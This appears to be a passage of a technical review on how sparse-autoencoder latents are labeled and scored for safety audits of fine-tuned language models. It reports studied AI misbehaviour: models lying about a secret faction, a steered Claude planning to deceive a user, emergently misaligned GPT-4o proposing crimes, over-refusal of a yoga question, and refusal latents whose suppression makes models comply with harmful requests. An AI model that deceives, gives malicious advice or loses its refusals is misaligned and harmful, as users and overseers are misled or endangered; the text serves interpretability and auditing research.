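- **Responsiveness:** whether natural passages that contain the labeled concept activate the latent more strongly than passages that don't.
- **Purity:** whether the latent's strong activations are limited to that concept.
- **Faithfulness:** whether steering with the latent makes the model produce the concept.

For clarity, a language model reads the label and writes passages that should activate the latent. The researchers compare them with random natural passages:

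clarity = |2 × P(written passage activates more strongly than random passage) − 1|

If the latent activates more strongly on the written passage in 80 percent of pairs, clarity is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Responsiveness applies the same formula to natural passages, which a judge rates 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly they express the concept. The researchers discard passages rated 1. Purity uses the same ratings but is lower when the latent activates strongly on unrelated text.

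The team evaluated 1,000 randomly chosen latents from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Neuronpedia's labels for the dictionary of 16,000 latents averaged 0.67 for responsiveness and 0.60 for purity, but only 0.43 for clarity. The labels often described roughly the right text but were not exact enough to reproduce it. For example, a latent that responds to the phrase "under someone's belt" was labeled "belt". That label fits the natural passages, but a model asked to write about belts will write about trousers instead of using the phrase.

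A mistake like this is harmless when the latent is about belts. But if a latent for the phrase "killing time" were mislabeled "killing" in the same way, a safety judge would probably flag it.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a more serious error, in which Neuronpedia had labeled a latent as third-person singular verbs when it actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. A more accurate label doesn't always lead to a better safety flag. A safety judge would have no reason to flag the original label, but could wrongly flag a corrected one that mentions "Hates", even though the latent concerns film titles.

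Larger dictionaries had worse labels. With 65,000 latents, the clarity of Neuronpedia's labels fell from 0.43 to 0.29. Puri and colleagues wrote better labels with an improved prompt, but the clarity of those labels also fell, from 0.57 to 0.46. They suspect that a larger dictionary divides concepts so finely that the labeler cannot express the differences. Model diffs often use dictionaries at least this large, so their labels may have the same problem.

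A latent can also have a second meaning that its label omits, even if the label has a high simulation score. Puri and colleagues examined existing labels for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 10% with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the full sample, and lower purity. The problem is probably smaller for latents in a sparse dictionary, because they tend to have fewer meanings than single neurons.

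When a label is too narrow, it is usually because the labeler saw only the top passages. In the "buffer" example from Paulo and colleagues, the label from the top passages scored 0.74 on detection, and the label that also covered "buff" and Buffy scored 0.93. But showing the labeler a wider sample doesn't always help. It lowered the detection score for the latent about food from 0.89 to 0.54.

A label based on the passages that activate a latent most strongly could miss a meaning that matters in a safety audit. Suppose a latent is strongly active on poisonings in crime novels and weakly active on real requests for poison. A label drawn from the top passages, such as "murder mystery plots", would receive a low safety score. If fine-tuning then makes the latent more active on real requests, the diff lists it as changed, but the old label still describes novels. Relabeling the latent using passages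 from the fine-tuned model's own conversations could reveal the change.

The judge's ratings can also be wrong. Puri and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini's ratings with those of the larger GPT-4o. The ratings matched on 93 percent of the passages that GPT-4o rated unrelated to the concept, but on only 45 percent of those it rated partly related. A graded safety score may be similarly unreliable in its middle grades, where many alarming but harmless labels are likely to fall.

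### Labels for what a latent does

Detection, fuzzing and simulation all test a label against text that the model reads. For safety, it is often more important to know what the latent makes the model write. Intervention scoring, another of Delphi's tests, measures this in four steps:

1. The model continues a prompt normally.
2. It continues the same prompt while the researchers strengthen the latent.
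3. A judge model calculates how probable the label is as a description of each continuation.
4. The researchers average the difference over many prompts.

In symbols, with z for the label,

S = average of [log p(z | steered text) − log p(z | normal text)]

If the label has a probability of 0.02 given the steered text and 0.01 given the normal text, that prompt contributes log 2, or about 0.69, to the score. Scores can be compared fairly only between interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention makes the model repeat one phrase whatever the prompt, and almost any judge could describe that. Paulo and colleagues therefore measure how far each intervention shifts the model's next-token predictions and compare scores at the same shift.

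In a test on latents from a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, latents from the trained dictionary had higher intervention scores than random ones, and real labels scored higher than randomly assigned labels. Across latents, the intervention score had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing score, so some latents that look meaningless in the text they respond to are easy to describe by their effects. A pipeline that discards every latent with a low fuzzing or detection score would lose some of these, including any that make the model behave harmfully.

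The faithfulness measure in FADE also depends on steering. Puri and colleagues steer at several strengths and record the share of outputs that contain the labeled concept:

faithfulness = (highest share − share with the latent set to zero) / (1 − share with the latent set to zero)

Neuronpedia's labels and the team's own averaged between 0.13 and 0.21 on faithfulness, depending on the dictionary and the experiment. Even at the best strength, steering usually added little of what the label described. Labels based on the words that a latent makes more likely scored higher on faithfulness, at 0.29, but lower on clarity than the team's own labels, at 0.38 against 0.57. One short description rarely covers both what activates a latent and how the latent affects the output, so a safety judge would ideally have a label for each.

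Faithfulness measures only increases in a concept. A latent that stops a model from refusing could be dangerous and still score zero for the label "refusals". The measure also doesn't check whether steered text remains coherent, so steering that makes a model repeat a single word can count as a success.

### Scores that change from one run to the next

Label scores need to be repeatable if researchers use them to decide which latents to keep. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured repeatability for simulation, detection, fuzzing and a version of FADE's purity. They studied about 250 latents in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the process at a time: the text collection, the random draw of activating passages, the labeler, or the wording of the label.

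Their main statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares real differences between latents with the noise in a single latent's score:

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

By the team's standard, an ICC below 0.50 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is good.

| What changed | Detection (Pythia / Apertus) | Fuzzing (Pythia / Apertus) |
|---|---|---|
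| Text collection | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of passages | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Labeler | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Detection was the most stable test overall, and it hardly depended on how the label was worded. But its scores were unreliable when new passages were drawn from the same collection. The ICC was 0.18, which means that the variance within a latent across draws was more than four times the variance between latents. Fuzzing was unreliable under every change, even when the label was paraphrased without changing its meaning. This complicates the earlier finding that fuzzing agrees best with human ratings.

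Together, these choices affected the scores more than the type of SAE did. For detection on Apertus, the text collection accounted for 50 percent of the variance and the SAE's design for 11 percent. Some of the text collection's effect is legitimate, since a latent for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But the scores were also unstable across two collections of general web text, where that explanation doesn't apply.

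Individual latents moved up and down the ranking across four text collections, but the mean detection score for Pythia did not reflect these changes, staying between 0.66 and 0.69. The team also compared lists of the 10 highest-scoring latents. For detection, simulation and purity, the lists from two draws of passages overlapped about as little as random lists would. Two random lists of 10 drawn from 250 latents share 0.4 latents on average. Comparing the labels themselves would not have revealed this instability, because they remained similar in meaning even when their scores differed widely.

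A safety audit depends on individual latents, so the averages provide little reassurance. Chance alone makes a fixed cutoff unreliable. With 20 passages and a cutoff of 0.8, a label whose true accuracy is 0.70 has a 24 percent chance of passing, and one whose true accuracy is 0.80 has a 37 percent chance of failing. An audit that discards latents whose labels score below the cutoff will discard a partly different set each time it is run, which could include a harmful one.

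Other pipelines may be more stable than these results suggest. The study used 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from each collection, or 320,000 tokens, while Paulo and colleagues collected activations over 10 million. With a larger collection and 100 activating passages per latent, a new draw should affect the scores less. The team also used only one judge model and one layer of each model. Their recommendation is easy to follow. They suggest repeating the scoring with new draws and distrusting the scores if the ICC is below 0.50 or if the overlap between top lists is less than twice that expected by chance.

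### Labelers that run experiments

A labeler can also test its explanations while writing a label, rather than after finishing it. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this with an agent, a system in which a language model works through a task in several steps and reacts to the results. The agent reads 10 top passages and proposes four explanations. For each explanation, it writes a new text that should activate the latent, runs the text through the model being studied and checks the activation. It then accepts, rejects or revises the explanation. It combines the ones it accepts into a label, which can therefore include more than one meaning.

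A comparison of SAGE with Neuronpedia's method covered 120 latents from three models, with GPT-5 as the labeler for both. Averaged over the 12 layers tested, the share of newly written texts that activated the latent was 0.59 with SAGE and 0.30 with Neuronpedia's method. The difference in accuracy at predicting activations on existing text was smaller, at 0.71 versus 0.64. SAGE's larger gain on the first test is partly due to how it revises its labels. It writes texts and checks whether they activate the latent, which is almost the same as that test.

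SAGE's corrections can still be useful. Neuronpedia's method labeled one latent as negative contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the label to "can't". It also tested a label about locks in computer code and confirmed that the latent did not activate on a sentence about turning the lock on a door. A safety audit needs the same kind of check, for example to see whether a latent labeled "attack" activates on violence, chess or heart disease. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a similar agent, with tools for proposing, refining and ranking hypotheses.

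Parkhamchuk and Payne had less success with their own agent. They began by checking Delphi's labels by hand for the first 50 latents in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary, and 19 of the labels failed. Seven covered too much or too little of the latent's activity, and seven described the input when the latent was about the model's next word. Two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. One of the wrong labels mentioned "short substrings", although the latent responded to tokens ending in "u". The 38 percent failure rate is a rough estimate because the sample was small and they set the criteria themselves.

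Their agent could examine weak activations, write counterexamples and steer the model. They then asked human interpretability researchers to label the same latents by hand, with access to Neuronpedia, prompt testing and steering. Delphi's tests gave these average scores on 27 latents:

| Labels written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
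| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

The embedding test uses a small model to compare the label with each passage for similarity of meaning.

According to Parkhamchuk and Payne, the judge has trouble applying labels with careful qualifications, so the experts' low scores do not show that they understood the latents least. In one case, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 percent on detection, while the expert's label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59 percent. In another, the expert found that a latent predicts a next word related to applications. That label scored 55 percent, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5 percent.

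They suggest that the quality of the latents may set a ceiling that all the methods are close to, but call their evidence for this weak. The experts' results don't support this very well. If there were such a ceiling, the experts' careful labels should score about as high as the others, but they scored more than 20 points lower on detection. A judge that cannot use detailed labels explains the gap better.

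Optimizing for such a judge makes labels worse. The agent spent 45 attempts rewording one label to gain 2 percentage points, without investigating the latent further. It rarely used steering, because information about a latent's effects does not raise a detection score. A simple script that tried several labeling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both Delphi and the agent. A safety audit that chose labels this way could reject "makes the model conceal fees" in favor of "customer questions about fees", which is easier to match to text.

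Cost also limits the use of agents. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per latent. At that price, labeling the 3,176 supposedly chat-only latents from Minder and colleagues would cost about $1,200 to $5,400, versus less than a dollar at Delphi's estimated price. An auditor could use an agent only on flagged latents, which would remove some false alarms but would not catch a harmful latent whose first label sounded harmless.

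### Testing a latent without a label

All of these scores mix the quality of a latent with the quality of its label. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, argue for evaluating latents without labels. A latent can have a consistent meaning that is hard to put into a sentence but that people may recognize from examples. Without a label, the result also doesn't depend on the labeler or its prompt.

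In the main test, an evaluator sees five passages, four that activate the latent at a similar strength and one intruder that does not activate it, and has to pick out the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. On 56 latents from a small model, SmolLM2 135M, human evaluators were right 65 percent of the time, and 78 percent when the activating passages came from the strongest tenth of activations. About one latent in seven scored below 30 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same test had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores.

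This agreement is much closer than Paulo and colleagues found for tests of written labels, probably partly because people and models did exactly the same task here. The two researchers were also the human evaluators.

For safety scoring, the intruder test would be most useful alongside a detection score. If evaluators can find the intruder but the label scores low on detection, the latent is probably consistent and needs a better label. If both scores are low, rewriting the label is unlikely to help. The intruders are not chosen to be near misses, so a high score doesn't prove that a latent is specific, nor does it show whether the latent has anything to do with harm. To judge harm, someone still has to read the passages or describe them, although a safety judge could work directly from the passages and avoid errors introduced by a label.

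The choice of passages matters even if a safety judge never sees a label. Paulo and Belrose ran another version of the test in which all five passages activated the latent, but one did so in a different range of strength. When four were from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51 percent of the time. If each latent meant the same thing at every strength, the result should have been close to 20 percent. A judge that reads only the top passages can therefore miss what a latent responds to at lower strengths.

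## Safety-related labels in a benign fine-tune: Gemma 2 after preference training

Even an accurate label doesn't show whether a change is harmful. Training that makes a model more helpful also changes latents that respond to violence, sexual content or attempts to get around safety rules. Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, labeled such changes in Gemma-2-9b-it, Google's instruction-tuned chat model, and in a version that a Princeton group had trained further with SimPO. SimPO is a preference-tuning method that trains a model to favor the higher-rated of two answers to the same request.

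The team set out to explain a difference in ratings rather than to study safety. On LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the SimPO version's overall rating was 20 points higher, or 15 after a correction for writing style. Its math rating was 10 points higher before that correction and 12 points lower after it.

### Finding and sorting the latents

Boughorbel and colleagues first trained a crosscoder on the two chat models. It had no latents exclusive to either model, and most relative decoder norms were between 0.3 and 0.6. They suggest this is likely because preference training adjusts a narrow range of behavior in a model that already follows instructions, and adds few new representations.

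They then compared each chat model with the original base model, training a separate crosscoder for each pair on a mix of web text and chat. Each crosscoder had 114,688 latents at layer 20. Using the BatchTopK rule and Minder and colleagues' test for latents that only look new, they found 113 latents unique to the instruction-tuned model and 92 unique to the SimPO version.

Claude 3 Opus received the documents with the highest activations for each of these latents and wrote a name of one to five words, a short description and a confidence rating. A second prompt grouped the descriptions into 30 categories, which formed seven larger classes. The class "Safety & Content Moderation" has six categories: harmful content, refusals, jailbreaks, sexual content, protection of minors, and stereotypes and bias. The team reports no detection scores or other tests of the labels.

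### What the percentages measure

According to the paper, SimPO increased safety mechanisms by 32.8 percent, multilingual capabilities by 43.8 percent and instruction-following by 151.7 percent. These figures are relative changes in each category's share of the two lists of latents. The safety class, for example, made up 16.07 percent of the instruction-tuned model's list and 21.35 percent of the SimPO version's, a 32.8 percent increase. The figures don't measure how strongly the latents activate, how often the model refuses or how safe its answers are.

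The shares represent small numbers of latents. They are consistent with totals of 112 and 89, slightly fewer than the 113 and 92 the team found, so a few latents probably went uncategorized.

| Class or category | Instruction-tuned (of 112) | SimPO (of 89) | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
| Instruction following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
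| Sexual content filtering | 5 | 7 | +76.2% |
| Code generation | 7 | 4 | −28.1% |
| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% |

The 32.8 percent increase in safety mechanisms comes from one more latent in a shorter list. The gap between the two shares is about one standard error, so chance alone could easily produce it. The lists also come from separately trained crosscoders, and a different random seed could change either one.

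The category shares are also a poor guide to behavior. The share for code generation fell by 28 percent, but the SimPO version's coding rating rose by 19 points, or 6 after the style correction. The safety share was 9 percent lower in a version trained with DPO, another preference-tuning method, and Boughorbel and colleagues conclude that DPO emphasizes safety less than SimPO does. But the DPO version had 16 safety latents and the SimPO version had 18, and the team did not test whether either model gave safer answers.

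The evidence is stronger that ordinary training adds many safety-related latents. They made up about a sixth of the list for the instruction-tuned model and a fifth for the SimPO version. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues also found several refusal latents with different triggers, and another for false information.

An auditor who treated safety relevance as evidence of harm would suspect about 20 latents in a model that nobody had trained to be harmful. Jiralerspong and Bricken's prompt would probably mark many of them HARMFUL, since its example flags ordinary dietary advice. Boughorbel and colleagues, however, count the same latents as safety improvements.

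### Topic, effect and direction of change

These opposite readings are possible because a single safety-relevance score tends to merge three questions:

- **Topic:** Does the latent respond to text about harm?
- **Effect:** Does the latent cause harmful behavior?
- **Direction:** Does the change in the latent make the model safer or less safe?

The category name "Sexual Content Filtering" mixes claims about what activates a latent, what effect the latent has, and whether a change in the category's share is good or bad. The documents can show that a latent is active on requests for explicit content. Without steering or a safety test, it is a guess that the latent filters such content or that a larger share for the category is an improvement.

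In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) searched for the latents that make Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B refuse harmful requests. They considered written labels unreliable for this purpose and sorted the latents by their effects. For each of seven kinds of harmful request, they picked latents whose directions resembled a known refusal direction and estimated how much each one influenced the start of the model's answer. Seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared for every kind of request. The others were specific to certain kinds and probably represent subjects such as violence or drugs.

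Suppressing the shared latents made the models comply with harmful requests much more often than suppressing the specific ones did. In Llama, suppressing the specific latents had little effect when the team held the shared ones at their original values. The team concludes that the specific latents detect harm and activate the shared ones, which produce the refusal. Suppressing the harm latents also lowered the probability that Gemma would begin its answer with "I", as in "I cannot help", by 0.71, compared with 0.06 for random latents.

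A harm latent of this kind has an alarming topic but helps keep the model safe. A safety judge might well ignore the shared latents, which Yeo and colleagues associate with harmless-sounding ideas such as compliance and approval, even though losing these latents would make the model much easier to misuse.

Larger models can work in a similar way. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) examines how Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model, responded when a user asked how to make methamphetamine. The latent that contributed most to the word "cannot" was a general harm latent, active on text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. Anyone who read only those passages would probably rank it among the most dangerous latents.

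To judge the direction of a change, an auditor needs to know both the latent's effect and whether fine-tuning made it more or less active. A rough estimate is

change in harmful behavior ≈ sⱼ × Δⱼ

Here sⱼ is the change in the rate of harmful answers when researchers strengthen latent j by one unit, and Δⱼ is the change in the latent's mean activation after fine-tuning. For a harm latent that triggers refusals, sⱼ is negative. In an invented case with sⱼ = −0.2 and Δⱼ = −0.5, the product is +0.10, so the estimated rate of harmful answers rises by 10 percentage points. The estimate is crude because latents interact and doubling the steering doesn't always double the effect.

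A list of latents exclusive to the fine-tuned model covers only increases, so it would omit a refusal latent that fine-tuning had weakened, even though that weakening could be the most dangerous change.

More refusal is not always an improvement either. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that a model steered toward refusal declined to explain the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

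Steering can also miss a latent's effect. Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found redundant refusal latents that stay inactive until researchers suppress others. An auditor who steers one latent at a time could see no change and wrongly dismiss that latent.

### Do "deception" latents activate when a model lies?

Deception labels are especially hard to interpret because lies usually contain no mention of lying, and much of the text about deception honestly describes other people's lies.

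Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for secrecy, manipulation, treacherous turns and biding one's time, but cautioned against reading too much into their existence. They point out that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. We should expect a model trained on many stories of betrayal to have such latents. The passages for "treacherous turns" include a complaint about online platforms that introduced advertising once they were dominant, and those for "biding time" include film dialogue about revenge.

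Some of these latents did affect behavior. When the researchers set the secrecy latent to five times its highest observed activation, Claude planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. This is good evidence that the latent can contribute to deception, but weak evidence that it does so at normal strengths. Setting a latent for hatred to 20 times its maximum produced racist text, though the researchers note that this doesn't mean the model would write such text in normal use. The same caution applies to alarming labels in Anthropic's later audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successors.

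DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested deception labels on actual lies. They wrote a political game in which the model secretly leads one faction and the other players demand to know which side it is on. The model is likely to lose if it tells the truth. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

The team then used a public dictionary for Gemma 2 to examine examples of these lies. Latents labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the examples. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

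In a second experiment, they steered more than 100 latents in Llama 3.3 70B, chosen mainly because their labels concerned deception, lying, identity or hidden plans. The model kept lying about its faction whether they suppressed or strengthened these latents. The steering tool itself seemed to work, since suppressing a latent for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them. There were a few exceptions:

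- Suppressing three latents at once occasionally prevented the lie, but made the text much less coherent.
- Strengthening a latent labeled "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie in response to prompts that it otherwise answered honestly.
- Strengthening one labeled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" led to guilty confessions. No safety judge would be likely to flag that label.

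This evidence is preliminary. DeLeeuw and colleagues ran few trials per model, and their prompt instructed the model to play "ruthlessly to win". They don't report activation rates or a comparison with honest speeches, so the secrecy latent may simply respond to a game about secret roles. Some of the lies they examined came from an earlier study of GPT-4, so in those cases Gemma was processing lies another model had written rather than generating its own. Steering could also have failed because of redundant latents like those Prakash and colleagues found.

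The dictionary as a whole may still contain useful information about lying. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect lies in Gemma-2-27B. Probes on SAE latents did about as well as probes on raw activations, or slightly worse. If this also holds for the models in the game, the information was available but spread over latents whose labels don't mention deception.

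DeLeeuw and colleagues saw something similar when they compared answers to 149 prompts about insider trading. Taken together, the latent activations separated answers in which the model made the trade from those in which it refused. But the latents that differed most had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Quantity fields in structured data". These latents may reflect differences in the prompts or in the form of the answers, and a model can make an illegal trade without lying about it.

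A better test would separate the subject of deception from the act of lying. *Telling FIBS* (2026) includes a data set that does this, with statements by language models playing Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors try to avoid discovery. Both the impostors and the crewmates, who have the honest role, make true and false statements. Crewmates rarely lie unprompted, so the researchers produced all 1,616 of their false statements by instructing the model to assert a specific falsehood. A latent that is active for impostors even when they tell the truth, but inactive when crewmates lie, represents the role rather than lying. The data set was designed for probes, but an auditor could use it to check a "deception" latent before trusting its label.

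### Finer safety categories

Broad categories such as "sexual content" make it harder to tell what has changed. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed collection of 1,758 labeled safety latents for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, covering pornography, politics, violence and terror. It does not compare models, but its method could be applied to latents that change during fine-tuning.

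They begin with pairs of texts that differ in one concept. A language model rewrites each text to remove the concept and keeps everything else as similar as possible. For example, "revealing" clothing becomes "modest attire", and a knife attack at a foot spa becomes a physical altercation. A latent passes the filter if it meets two conditions:

precision = active concept texts / all active texts > 0.75

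recall = active concept texts / all concept texts > 0.20

The recall threshold is low because a useful latent may represent only a small part of a broad concept. The rewritten texts serve as near misses, so the filter removes many latents that respond only to the general setting. The filter also saves money because the labeler doesn't have to describe latents that fail it.

Weng and colleagues also devised a simpler version of the simulation test, in which the judge predicts only whether the latent would be active in each of eight segments of a text. The judge generated about 55 percent fewer tokens, and the scores had a correlation of 0.8 with those from the token-by-token test. The labels were far from exact. Those written by DeepSeek-R1, the best of three labelers, had an average simulation score of 0.33.

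Finer labels can separate latents that a broad category would combine. Of three latents for pornographic websites, two responded to surface patterns such as number codes and address format. The third was active on real sites but mostly inactive on similar-looking invented addresses, so it seems to reflect information the model has learned about a site.

The number of safety latents also depends heavily on the dictionary. At the same place in the model, the team found 366 with 20 active latents per token, 1,160 with 200, and none with 2,000. Raw counts like the 18 and 19 in Gemma therefore partly reflect the crosscoder's settings.

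Better labels still mainly describe the topic, and latents with similar topics can have opposite effects. When Weng and colleagues strengthened a profanity latent, the share of unsafe answers to abusive prompts rose from 0 to 84 percent. Strengthening a pornography latent raised the unsafe share from 22 to 74 percent, but the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 49.8 to 27.9 percent, close to what guessing would score. When that latent was strengthened less, the unsafe share was 29 percent.

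Other latents in the same collection appear to protect users. For an English request related to child sexual abuse, latents for exploitation became active before the model refused. For a malicious request in Hindi, the corresponding latents were weak or inactive, and the model failed to refuse. The team did not test this link by steering, but the pattern suggests that a fine-tune could become more dangerous by losing latents with disturbing labels. The collection doesn't cover deception or self-replication, which Weng and colleagues leave for future work.

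### How many flags are real

Even a fairly accurate flag produces mostly false alarms if harmful changes are rare. In an invented example, fine-tuning changes 1,000 latents, and 5 of these changes make the model more harmful. The flag catches 4 of the 5 but also marks 5 percent of the other 995, or about 50:

precision = 4 / (4 + 0.05 × 995) ≈ 4 / 54 ≈ 7%

A harmless fine-tune with the same number of changed latents would have about 50 flags. The number of false alarms would vary by about 7 between such models, so an auditor could not tell the harmful model from the harmless one by counting flags.

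The assumed false-alarm rate of 5 percent is close to the overall rate at which Jiralerspong and Bricken's labeler flagged latents, but it may be too low for chat training. If an auditor flagged every latent in a class as broad as the one in the Gemma study, the rate could be 21 percent, the share in the SimPO version. The auditor would then raise about 209 false alarms along with the 4 real cases, so only about 2 percent of the flags would be real. For half of the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.4 percent.

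A graded score with a high cutoff can shorten the list. *SAFER* (2025), a study of reward models, which score answers during training, had GPT-4o rate latents for relevance to safety and kept only those rated 5, the maximum. This removes doubtful cases, but a harm latent that triggers refusals could easily receive a 5 too.

Steering and the direction of change provide information that a label lacks. The next table continues the invented example, assuming that 3 of the 4 harmful latents on the list became more active and that the fourth, a refusal latent, became less active. It also assumes that steering reveals an effect on harmful behavior for 3 of these 4 latents and for 9 of the 50 false alarms, and that most of these 9 help the model refuse.

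| Latents kept on the list | Number | Harmful changes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged latents | 54 | 4 | 7% |
| Only those that became more active | 33 | 3 | 9% |
| Only those with an effect under steering | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| Only those whose effect and change together increase harm | 4 | 3 | 75% |

Keeping only the latents that became more active helps little and discards the weakened refusal latent. Steering helps more but still leaves in 9 latents that make the model safer. Multiplying the steering effect by the change in activation removes 8 of those 9, because strengthening a latent that supports refusal normally reduces harm.

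Each filter also misses one of the 5 harmful changes, so the final list contains 3. Steering showed no effect for one, and the labeler never flagged the other. The unflagged latent might have a label about approval or formal declarations. If the auditor steered a random 50 of the 946 unflagged latents, the chance of including it would be about 5 percent.

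## GPT-4o trained on bad advice: steering latents before labeling them

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI steered 1,000 changed latents, kept the ten that did most to make the model misbehave, and only then worked out what those ten represent. Most pipelines instead label changed latents first, then steer a few of the flagged ones. In this method, a latent's safety score is its measured effect on behavior, so a misleading label can't change the score.

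Wang and colleagues were studying emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data makes a model harmful in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues had discovered it earlier in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to everyday questions. Wang's team found that bad advice has the same effect. They used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example in which a user asks for ten ways to make money quickly. A model fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance starts its list with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

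The team measured misalignment by giving each model 44 prompts, such as a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. A GPT-4o grader rated the malice of each answer from 1 to 5, and the misalignment score is the percentage of answers rated 4 or 5. Models fine-tuned on correct advice did not become misaligned. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

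### From 2.1 million latents to ten

The team trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using text from the model's original training. They then applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning. The search had four steps:

1. They ran both models on the 44 prompts and calculated how much each latent's mean activation changed.
2. They ranked the latents by their increase, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000. A latent's number is its place in this ranking, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest increase.
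3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents at one fixed strength. The 40 with the strongest effect went on to a finer test, which left ten.
4. They labeled the ten, using descriptions from OpenAI's o3 model and their own reading of the texts that activate each latent most.

The finer test compares latents at the strongest setting that still produces readable text. For each of the 40, the team tried 15 steering strengths, from 0.05 to 0.75 times the typical length of an activation vector at that layer. They used the highest strength α* at which no more than 10 percent of the answers were incoherent:

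causal score(j) = misalignment score with latent j at strength α* − misalignment score without steering

Suppose that steering with a latent at a strength of 0.30 makes 12 percent of answers misaligned and 6 percent incoherent, while a strength of 0.35 makes 20 percent misaligned and 14 percent incoherent. The second setting exceeds the limit on incoherence, so the latent's causal score is based on the first. If the unsteered model scores zero, the causal score is 12 points.

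Subtracting the ten latents from the misaligned models reduced harmful answers but did not always eliminate them. Subtracting latent #10 almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but left some in the model trained on bad legal advice.

Steering every latent in the dictionary would take too much computation. Even with one answer per prompt, steering 1,000 latents requires 44,000 answers, and steering the full 2.1 million would require more than 92 million. The ranking in step 2 therefore determines which latents are steered, but it only roughly predicts their effects. None of the nine latents that rose more than #10 made the final list, and six of the ten latents on that list ranked below 200th. A search limited to the top 200, as in the later replications, would have missed those six.

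### Ten labels, few of them alarming

The table lists the ten latents. The last column gives each latent's rank when the team used examples from the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts.

| Latent | Label | Texts that activate it | Rank on fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships | 58 |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | Satirical bad advice, often unethical or reckless | 73 |
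| #31 | Sarcasm/satire | Sarcastic tone in reported speech | 45 |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic dialogue | 47 |
| #340 | "What not to do" | Sarcastic reversals of common sense | 795 |
| #274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction about many franchises | Below 1,000 |
| #401 | Misc. fiction/narration | Mixed genres | 573 |
| #249 | Understatement | Events played down in stories | 322 |
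| #269 | Scathing review | Snarky reviews of entertainment and experiences | 316 |
| #573 | First person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue | Below 1,000 |

A safety judge that read only these labels would probably flag "toxic persona" and perhaps "sarcastic advice". Jiralerspong and Bricken's prompt lists ten kinds of concern but doesn't mention sarcasm. The judge would probably not flag "understatement", "misc. fiction/narration" or "first person narrative", although steering with any of these latents can make GPT-4o give malicious answers.

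The label for #249, the understatement latent, matters most for an audit because it sounds harmless. This was one of the main latents that subtly wrong advice tended to activate, and developers are most likely to overlook that kind of data. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate #31 and #55 instead.

Even the "toxic persona" latent is less obvious from its top passages than its name suggests. The top web texts include captured German airmen joking about their attacks, a satirical passage about Texas using prisoners of war as slaves, and a news report on an Australian award for sexist remarks. The latent is often most active on tokens other than the offensive ones. The team chose the name after also looking at chat data, the words the latent makes more likely, and answers from the steered model, which sounded like a comically evil character. Because the name is based partly on steering,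 its accuracy is little evidence of how well a labeler would have done with the passages alone.

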